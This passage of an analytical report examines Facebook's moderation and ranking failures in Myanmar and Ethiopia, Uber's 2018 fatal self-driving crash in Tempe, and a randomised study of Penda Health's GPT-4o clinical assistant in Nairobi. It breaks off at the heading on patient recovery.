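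Large companies receive many warnings, most of which come to nothing, but this one came with a riot, a government shutdown and a measured failure of the reporting system. When Amnesty asked what Facebook had done in response before 2017, Meta declined to answer because Rohingya refugees were suing it. Most of the public record of those years therefore comes from the people who gave the warnings.

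### What investigators established about Myanmar

The main UN inquiry, the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar, reported to the Human Rights Council in September 2018. It held the army chiefly responsible and called for courts to try senior officers for genocide. It described Facebook as a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It called the company's response "slow and ineffective".

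The mission reported a post four times for calling a human rights defender a traitor who had allegedly helped its investigators. Commenters were calling for people to find and kill him. Each time, Facebook replied that the post broke no rule. The company removed it several weeks later, after the mission went through a personal contact there. Months afterwards, at least 16 copies were still circulating. This is a single case, but the reports came from a UN body and concerned a death threat, at a time when Myanmar was under international scrutiny.

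Later work linked much of the hate speech to the military. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examined 43 pages that Facebook had removed in August 2018. The pages shared administrators and IP addresses and often published the same material within minutes of one another. The investigators concluded that the pages formed a single network with clear ties to the military, and found thousands of hateful posts on them from the second half of 2017. Facebook had removed 37 of the pages for misrepresenting who ran them. Detecting that requires different tools from detecting hate speech, because classifying posts one at a time cannot reveal that the military runs what looks like a celebrity fan page.

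BSR was more cautious than the UN about Facebook's part in the violence. It wrote that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood", although posts had been linked to violence, and it warned against overestimating Facebook's role when the state had the duty to protect people. In Facebook's announcement of the assessment, Warofka nevertheless said it concluded that Facebook had not been doing enough before 2018 to stop people using it to incite violence, and that the company agreed. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) objected that news outlets had reported an apology that the assessment does not really contain. The clearest admission is therefore in the announcement, and after November 2018 the company could not claim that it was unaware of the danger.

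### What is inferred about the ranking

All of these failures could have happened on a feed that showed the newest posts first. The army could still have run fake pages, and Facebook could still have ignored reports. Amnesty makes the stronger claim that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred of the Rohingya and so contributed to the atrocities.

Its best evidence comes from the Facebook Papers, internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed to the US Congress in 2021. Research from 2016 concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. In August 2019, an employee wrote that there was compelling evidence that the product's core mechanics, including optimising for engagement, were a significant reason why hate speech flourished on the platform. These statements come from people with access to the data, and they make it likely that ranking had a similar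 effect in Myanmar.

But the statements Amnesty quotes are about Facebook in general, the 2016 research looked at political groups in Germany, and neither measures how far ranking spread anti-Rohingya posts in 2017. The best-known version of engagement ranking, which gave comments and shares much more weight, arrived in January 2018, after the worst of the violence. Earlier versions also rewarded reactions, though perhaps less strongly.

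The evidence from Myanmar itself is suggestive. After the Mandalay riots, Facebook released stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which users could post under hateful content. An activist involved in the campaign told Amnesty that the algorithm counted each sticker as engagement and showed the post to more people. This account matches the scoring formula, but nobody outside Facebook measured the effect. The researcher Raymond Serrato found that interactions in a nationalist group with 55,000 members tripled on 24 and 25 August 2017, when Rohingya militants attacked security posts. Ranking may have contributed to the increase, but any major news event would also raise interactions.

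To settle the question, Facebook would have to compare how many people saw the posts with how many would have seen them in a feed without engagement ranking:

amplification = views under engagement ranking ÷ views with newest posts first

Only the company has the data to calculate that ratio, and even a large ratio would not show how many of those views led to violence. Amnesty cites a study of a similar question about radio, in which David Yanagizawa found 65% to 77% more killings in Rwandan villages that could receive a station broadcasting genocidal propaganda than in villages that could not. Mass media can therefore increase atrocities, but a radio station chooses what to broadcast, and the Rwandan result cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect in Myanmar, where the army organised the attacks.

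It is well established that Facebook let an organised hate campaign run for years on a service it barely moderated. Its ranking algorithm probably spread the campaign further, but it is unknown whether fewer Rohingya would have died under a different one.

Facebook's researchers had seen its recommendations promote extremism in Germany before the Myanmar army's campaign, so the underlying fault did not first appear in Myanmar. Myanmar was early evidence of how much harm the same fault could contribute to in a country where the army was preparing to attack a minority, Facebook had hardly any content reviewers, and people had few other sources of news.

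### The Explore feed test

Facebook ran a more direct test of how much its feed affects what people see. In October 2017, in the six countries named earlier, it moved posts by publishers and other organisations into a separate tab called Explore. These posts could stay in the main feed only if someone paid to promote them. Facebook had not asked users or publishers first, which raises a separate ethical question.

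Filip Struhárik, a journalist at the Slovak newspaper Denník N, used public data to show that the 60 largest Slovak media pages were soon getting about a quarter as many likes, comments and shares as before the test. The test had no comparison group within each country, so his figures only compare engagement before and after the change. Still, readers losing interest in the news is unlikely to explain such a large drop within days, just as Facebook moved it.

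The loss fell hardest on outlets that relied on Facebook. Suppose two sites each get 1,000 visits a day, and visits from Facebook fall by three-quarters. A small site that got 600 of its visits from Facebook loses 450, or 45% of its traffic. An established newspaper that got 100 from Facebook loses 75, or 7.5%.

Facebook ended the test on 1 March 2018 after the poor survey results, and acknowledged complaints that the change had made important information harder to find. By then it had announced a milder worldwide change that kept a single feed but ranked posts from friends and relatives above those from publishers. Because of the experiment, Facebook did not split the feed elsewhere, but it still wanted to show people less from publishers.

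The test is unusually clear evidence about early deployment. The software plainly caused the drop, the drop came first in the test countries, and the same design would have done similar damage to publishers anywhere. The test also slightly strengthens the case against the ranking in Myanmar, because it showed that where Facebook puts a post can change its reach several times over. However, it moved publishers' posts out of the feed and did not measure how ranking treats hateful posts.

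### Ethiopia after the admission

Ethiopia tested whether the company had learned from Myanmar. The war between the federal government and Tigrayan forces began in November 2020, two years after the company's admission, and lasted until November 2022. Addis Standard reports that Ethiopian civil society groups and human rights experts repeatedly warned Meta that dangerous rhetoric on its platforms was increasing tensions.

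Facebook still had a language gap in Ethiopia. Reuters reported from Haugen's documents that in 2020 the company had no classifier for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, the country's two most widely spoken languages. An internal report from March 2021, obtained by CNN, found that armed groups were using Facebook to incite violence against ethnic minorities in Ethiopia and warned that the measures in place were not enough. This is much stronger evidence than the general statements about ranking because it concerns Ethiopia, dates from the war and comes from the company's own staff.

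Facebook said in November 2021 that it had added detection technology in Amharic and Oromo and had reviewers working in Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali. It said it had acted on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia between May and October, about 98% of which it found before users reported them. Like the 63% figure from Myanmar, the 98% leaves out hate speech that stayed online. The company also took down, within days, a post in which Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, urged citizens to take up arms and bury the Tigrayan forces. In Myanmar, it had waited until 2018 to ban the commander of the army.

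On 3 November 2021, at about the time Facebook took down the prime minister's post, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, outside his home in the city of Bahir Dar. Facebook posts had named him, shown his photograph and accused him of crimes. His son, Abrham Meareg, says that he reported the posts before the killing and that Facebook told him eight days afterwards that one of them broke its rules. Amnesty International's *‘A death sentence for my father’* (2023), which quotes him in its title, argues that Meta contributed to abuses against Tigrayans through both its algorithms and its failure to moderate. Cases like this one directly support the claim about moderation, but as in Myanmar, outsiders cannot measure how much the algorithms contributed.

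In December 2022 Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Nairobi, where a contractor employed the company's reviewers for Ethiopia. The other claimants are Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian human rights researcher at Amnesty, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group. Tekle's involvement gives Amnesty an interest in the outcome. The claimants want Meta to change its ranking, hire more reviewers for the region and pay more than a billion dollars into a fund for victims. Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the claim because the company was not registered in Kenya. On 3 April 2025 the High Court rejected that argument and let the case proceed, but it did not decide whether Meta was liable.

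The case could produce the missing evidence on ranking if the court orders Meta to disclose its records. It also matters outside Ethiopia because the claimants are suing in the country where Meta's contractor did the work, and Meta has hired contractors in many countries.

In 2018 BSR advised Facebook to conduct human rights assessments in other high-risk markets. In December 2021, more than a year into the war in Ethiopia, the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, was still recommending one for that country. The company had learned part of the lesson from Myanmar. It hired people, built classifiers and removed dangerous posts by powerful men, but mostly after the fighting had started.

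Most internet users in Myanmar went online mainly through Facebook, while only about a tenth of Ethiopians used it. Rumours can spread from people with phones to people without them, so Facebook could still have done serious harm in Ethiopia, but its low use there makes its overall effect on the war harder to estimate. Facebook had too few reviewers and labelled posts in the languages of both countries, and the same shortage can arise in any language whose speakers a company considers too few or too poor to justify the cost.

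### The moderators in Nairobi

Content reviewers have to view the material that users complain about. From 2019 until early 2023, Facebook's reviewers for much of sub-Saharan Africa worked in Nairobi for Sama, an American outsourcing company. They watched footage of killings, sexual violence and child abuse for hours a day. TIME reported in 2022 that some took home as little as $1.50 an hour.

Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator whom Sama dismissed after he tried to organise a union, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022. Another 185 moderators sued in 2023 after losing their jobs when Sama stopped doing content moderation. They alleged that the dismissals were unlawful and that the next contractor had blacklisted them. Meta again argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, but in September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that both cases could proceed against it.

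A psychiatrist, Ian Kanyanya, assessed 144 of the 185 moderators for the court case and found severe or extremely severe post-traumatic stress disorder in 81% of them. Moderators who felt worst may have been the most willing to come forward, but even if none of the other 41 had the disorder at that level, about 117 of the 185, or 63%, did. It is harder to say how much of the illness the work caused, because the assessments have no baseline from before the job and some moderators had fled wars, including the one in Ethiopia. Sama and Meta have said that moderators had access to counselling.

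Facebook knew about this danger before most of the harm in Nairobi. American moderators had sued it in 2018 over trauma from the same kind of work, and in May 2020 it agreed to pay $52 million to settle. The Kenyan cases show an employer's known risk recurring where workers had less protection, so they are not an early warning. Classifiers did not cause the trauma, and better ones could reduce how much moderators have to watch, but those classifiers depend on labels from people who have already watched the videos.

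### Fewer removals since 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would change its moderation to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes, and that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and the most serious violations. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) compiles Meta's own worldwide figures on the effect of this change.

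| Facebook worldwide | Second half of 2024 | Second half of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removals for violence and incitement | 11.5 million | 1.4 million |
| Share found before a user report | 98% | 71–81% |
| Removals for hateful conduct | 12.2 million | 2.5 million |
| Share found before a user report | 95% | 66–74% |

Meta has a serious argument for the change. Wrongful removals silence people too, and in Myanmar they could hide evidence of crimes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claims that the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content worldwide. But that is a share of everything people posted, hundreds of billions of items in a quarter. Even if all 2.5 million removals for hateful conduct had been mistakes, the figure would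 still have been far below 0.1%.

Sources disagree about whether users now see more hate. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports small increases in violent content, bullying and harassment in the first figures after Meta changed its policies. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a surge in threats to American lawmakers, and that Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not risen during 2025. Prevalence is the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules, so it measures exposure better than a count of removals does. However, Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, so some posts that once counted as violations no longer do.

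A worldwide average would also hide a sharp rise in hateful posts in a small market. Myanmar had roughly 1% of Facebook's users in 2018. If Myanmar accounted for 1% of all views, and hateful posts there rose fivefold, from 0.02% of views to 0.10%, the global figure would rise by 0.0008 percentage points. Meta publishes prevalence to two decimal places, so a rise that small would usually not show.

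Human Rights Myanmar tested Facebook's moderation in Myanmar between August 2025 and July 2026. It identified 232 posts that it judged serious enough for international law to permit or require restrictions, more than half of them aimed at the Rohingya. It monitored each post for a month, then reported those still online and appealed when Facebook rejected a report.

| Stage | Posts removed | Posts still online |
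| --- | --- | --- |
| After one month without a report from the researchers | 132 | 100 |
| After the researchers' reports | 3 | 97 |
| After their appeals | 13 | 84 |

In the first month, 57% of the posts disappeared, which suggests that Facebook's moderation in Burmese is far better than in 2014, though some users may have deleted their own posts. The reporting system did much worse. Many rejections arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report, and many appeal rejections arrived exactly 156 hours after the appeal. The researchers suspect that some reports expired in a queue, although batch processing could produce the same pattern. In 2017, Rio had noticed that many responses came within minutes of the 48-hour mark.

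The sample cannot show how common hate speech is, and it excludes the most dangerous posts, which the researchers reported immediately for safety. Sampling began after Meta changed its policy, so it also cannot show whether moderation in Myanmar got worse. The researchers tried to measure amplification but gave up because the platforms disclose too little. But new accounts began receiving recommendations for discriminatory posts soon after they were used to search for terms related to minorities.

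Better software could offset some of the lost removals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* credits large language models with reducing nudity on Facebook in 2026. Such models may need fewer labelled examples in each language, which would help with Burmese or Oromo, although their safety training covers some languages less well than others. Meta could show whether the models work in high-risk countries by publishing prevalence and removals for each one. The UN mission criticised the lack of such figures for Myanmar in 2018, and Meta's enforcement reports still give only worldwide totals.

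## Uber's self-driving car tests in Arizona

After a death in Arizona, an outside investigator obtained Uber's data and published its findings, whereas only Meta has the data to measure what its ranking did in Myanmar and Ethiopia. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. KPBS (2019) identified her as Elaine Herzberg. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. In its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the board described the crash as the first fatal one involving a test vehicle under the control of an automated driving system.

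### From San Francisco to Tempe

In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a state permit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Uber needed the same permit as the 20 other companies testing there, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Uber Moves Self-Driving Fleet to Arizona* (2016). Uber replied that the rule covered only cars that could drive without a person controlling or monitoring them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber moves self-driving fleet to Arizona after program shut down in California* reports that Uber compared its prototypes to Teslas running Autopilot. Uber planned to put two people in the front of each car, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016). But people had already seen some of the cars run red lights, according to IBTimes UK's *Uber takes self-driving cars to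 Arizona after California revokes registration*.

On 21 December the department revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber trucked them to Arizona the next day. Galvan (2016) reported in *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* that Governor Doug Ducey had been promoting his state on social media as an alternative to California. Somerville and Sage (2016) reported in *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* that Arizona required only the registration that any car needs.

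Governor Ducey's executive order of August 2015 allowed testing with or without a person in the car, provided that someone could direct it if necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies testing empty cars to submit a written statement, but the state had no process for checking it. Uber always had someone inside its cars, so it submitted nothing.

The industry did not leave California after the dispute. By January 2019 the state had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator, and Uber was testing in San Francisco again before the Tempe crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber moves its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration* (2016) had reported that some experts thought the dispute could damage the state's future as a centre for the technology.

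### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own records. The car used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or unknown, and used the label and the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the object as new.

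| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
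| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking steadily from left to right. The sensors detected her early enough, but the software kept losing the evidence that she was crossing. It also assumed that nobody would cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the movements of someone it had continually labelled as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

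With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it registered an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point, called action suppression, to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and waited for the operator to intervene without alerting her. If hard braking could not prevent the crash after that, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gently, not to brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

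The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel at 0.02 seconds, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The pause was a dangerous design, but removing it would not have been enough. The distance a car needs to stop is:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact, travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph). Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of about 27 metres. The software also had to increase its braking gradually. Even if it had immediately begun braking as hard as those limits allowed, the car would have hit her at roughly 35 mph. The more important failure came in the previous four seconds, when the software could not predict her path.

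Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The simulated car recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber was testing its own fix, but the result agrees with what the records show about the fault.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard car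 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond.

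The safety driver had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching it closely. Researchers call this automation complacency, and it gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable. The NTSB had already found driver inattention and overreliance on automation in a 2016 crash in Florida, so Uber had good reason to expect the problem.

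Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one watching the road and the other recording events. Uber then removed this safeguard by giving both jobs to one person with a tablet. The change let it put more cars on the road. Cruise, a General Motors affiliate, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and they retrained nine and dismissed nine. The testing division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. It used motorised dummies to train its operators to expect jaywalkers, but its software did not account for them.

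The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Further factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. The operator could have prevented the death, so putting her first is defensible. But the NTSB also found that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and Uber had made one person its main protection against software it knew was unfinished.

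### Why the cause became known

The operator told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the Uber tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and records that police obtained from the streaming company showed that a programme had been playing on her account throughout the trip. Without these records, investigators might have concluded that the tablet was a dangerous distraction and recommended redesigning it.

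Investigators could check Uber's data in a similar way. They compared the speeds and movements it recorded with those stored separately in Volvo's equipment, and the two matched.

Researchers had no such access in the lending and platform cases. CGAP promised to erase the Tanzanian lenders' records, and Uber kept its monthly ride figures for São Paulo private. Congress requires the NTSB to investigate transport accidents and determine their causes, and the board publishes its reports. The board does not assign legal blame, and nobody can use its reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages. These limits probably make companies more willing to cooperate.

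Usually only a serious accident prompts this kind of investigation. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. That list alone might have reassured a regulator. The camera recordings would have been a much better warning, because they could show operators using their phones before anyone was hurt.

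### Whether Arizona's rules caused the death

Uber was testing in five places, which is the strongest reason to think that the rules determined only where someone died. Its whole fleet of these Volvos, including the cars in San Francisco and Pittsburgh, ran the same software, so a pedestrian crossing in the middle of a block could have exposed the fault in any of them.

California's permit might not have prevented the crash. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the state required companies to test their cars in controlled conditions first and to use a trained operator who actively monitored the car. Uber's operator had completed at least three weeks of training, and the company already banned phone use. California did not require a second operator. The NTSB also noted that no comprehensive study had measured whether any state's rules worked.

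A permit process could still have helped if reviewers had asked how Uber would detect an inattentive operator, because Uber would have had to admit that it rarely checked. Under Arizona's rules, no one had occasion to ask this while the Tempe centre grew to 40 cars and 254 operators.

Lax rules therefore helped bring the cars to Arizona and removed one chance to catch the danger, but they did not cause the software fault or the operator's decision to watch television. A demanding review could plausibly have saved Herzberg, but the evidence does not show that the permit Uber refused to apply for in 2016 would have.

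### What Uber and the states changed

Uber stopped testing everywhere the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. A new camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, accounted for the possibility of jaywalking, and braked hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber also created a separate safety department. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit.

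Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but by November 2019 Arizona had not changed its rules, so any other company could still test as Uber had. The city of Tempe did change the crash site. It replaced a decorative brick path on the median, which looked like a walkway, with rocks.

Pennsylvania learned more from the fatal crash than Arizona, where it happened. Pennsylvania officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced their July 2018 guidance. In it, they ask companies for a plan to deal with inattention, and for either a second operator or enhanced training when testing above 25 mph. Applying is voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and officials asked each one for more information before granting a permit.

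Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, urged other developers to set up safety management systems too. "You do not have to have the crash first," he said, as Transport Topics reported.

### Federal crash reporting since 2021

When Herzberg died, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, had no standards for self-driving systems. It invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not evaluate them. By late 2019 it had received 16. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate the assessments, but the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still describes them as voluntary and says there are no federal risk-management requirements for tests on public roads.

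NHTSA instead ordered 108 companies in 2021 to report crashes involving self-driving systems or advanced driver assistance, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The order is still in force, but NHTSA loosened it in June 2025. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes the main changes for self-driving cars.

| Type of crash | Before June 2025 | Now |
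| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, hospital treatment or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Minor crash | Report every one | Report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the self-driving car struck something |

NHTSA argues that it often took several days to follow up anyway, and that companies usually contacted it directly about notable crashes. It estimates that the changes cut annual paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) reported that the agency's chief counsel said the changes would let manufacturers "develop faster". Consumer Reports objected that companies no longer have to report some crashes in which a car using driver assistance needs towing.

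The gaps in the public data matter more than the longer deadline. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies need not report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports alone. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold details that an outsider would need to understand a crash like the one in Tempe: the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for.

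Crash reports can still reveal a pattern before anyone dies. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the developer Avride after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The worst known injury was minor. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* says the agency cited cars changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to stop for stationary ones. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update their software. Avride said its incidents per mile had steadily declined, but the federal crash-reporting order does not require the figures outsiders would need to check this. The crashes also suggest that safety monitors remain an unreliable safeguard.

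NHTSA receives crash reports only after a crash, and a company can still launch a new vehicle before the agency has examined its safety case. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began a commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had itself certified that they met federal standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency began examining the basis for that claim the same day.

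Governments have started writing more rules for self-driving cars. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports on a new law in Texas. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) says the federal government is developing requirements for how the cars drive. NHTSA also plans to develop repeatable tests of driving ability, but the Office of Management and Budget lists that project as a request for public comment on how to assess the cars.

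## An AI assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, planned to measure the effects of its AI assistant while introducing it, whereas investigators examined Uber's test car only after it had killed someone. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses a language model from OpenAI to check clinicians' notes and warn them of possible mistakes. At the end of January 2025, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 of its clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares the care that the two groups recorded up to mid-April. Before that comparison had finished, PATH (2025), a global health non-profit, announced a separate randomised trial of the tool.

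Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, so clinical officers often make hard decisions with no senior colleague to ask. A tool that catches some of their mistakes could do a lot of good. Evidence that it works would be as useful to other countries as evidence that it fails.

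### How the tool works during a visit

The clinician types notes into an electronic record with separate fields for the main complaint, history and examination, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Whenever the clinician moves out of a field, the software sends everything written so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda's instructions to the model include Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of good and bad notes. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

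The assistant shows a green tick when it finds no concerns. For moderate concerns, it shows a yellow bell that the clinician can open or ignore. For serious concerns, a red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. In one visit, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. A red alert warned that nothing in the notes pointed to the kind of infection metronidazole treats, and the clinician removed the prescription. The clinician could also have closed the window and kept the prescription, because the tool cannot change a clinician's decision.

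It also relies only on what the clinician has written. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy whom Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The model could not have flagged the heart rate if nobody had recorded it.

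### Alerts that clinicians ignored or never saw

An earlier version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically, but in testing, closing a red alert triggered another check, sometimes of unfinished notes, which led to another alert. Penda then changed what triggered a check. It added the green tick after noticing that clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

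Other faults appeared only with real patients. When many clinicians used the tool at once, its answers arrived too late to help, until engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that the tool flagged missing blood-pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, by which point advice about the prescription was useless.

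Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. For comparison, the software also checked the other clinicians' notes in shadow mode, without showing them the results. At first the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing very little. During this period an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after the software produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw these alerts, because the software did not yet display alerts reliably or record who had acknowledged them.

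From March, managers and respected colleagues coached the clinicians, and Penda showed each one how they ranked at resolving alerts. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the other group. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, and by 12.7% afterwards. Penda had also repaired the software, so it is unknown how much the coaching contributed. A drawback of ranking clinicians this way is that the model itself determines when an alert is resolved, so a clinician may be able to clear an alert by writing a fuller note without treating the patient any differently.

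### What the reviewing doctors found

The group with the tool had 57 clinicians and 20,589 visits, and the other group had 49 clinicians and 18,990 visits. The visits add up to 39,579, but the published total is 39,849, which seems to come from writing 20,589 as 20,859. OpenAI recruited 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing about the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error.

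Korom and colleagues emphasise relative reductions, but they also give the number of visits needed to avoid one error, from which the underlying rates follow:

absolute reduction = 1 ÷ visits per error avoided

error rate without the tool = absolute reduction ÷ relative reduction

For diagnosis, 1 ÷ 18.1 is 5.5 percentage points, and 5.5 ÷ 0.16 gives an error rate of about 35% without the tool.

| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided |
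| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% | 13.9 |

The tool would prevent about 22,000 diagnostic errors and 29,000 treatment errors a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The reviewers would still find fault with the treatment in about half of visits.

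*Editor's Pick*, a commentary from UCSF CODEX, warns that unusually high error rates may have inflated the reductions. The scale was strict enough to count prescribing a broader antibiotic than necessary as an error, so many of the 29,000 errors would never have injured anyone. The reviewers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, but random disagreement of that kind usually makes a real difference harder to detect rather than creating a false one.

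A more serious problem is that the reviewers saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 in the other group. Suppose two clinicians both ask a mother how often her child has vomited, but only the one with the tool writes down the answer, after a reminder. The reviewers would record an error for the clinician without it, although both children received the same care.

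*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments and then revised the plan. A physician examined the same patient independently and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and liked the advice. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, as the reviewers in Nairobi had. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection gave mixed results.

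The Kano results show that reviewers reading notes can see an improvement that a doctor in the room cannot. They do not prove that the gains in Nairobi existed only in the notes, because the Kano workers had less training than Penda's clinical officers and used a different tool.

### Whether patients recovered

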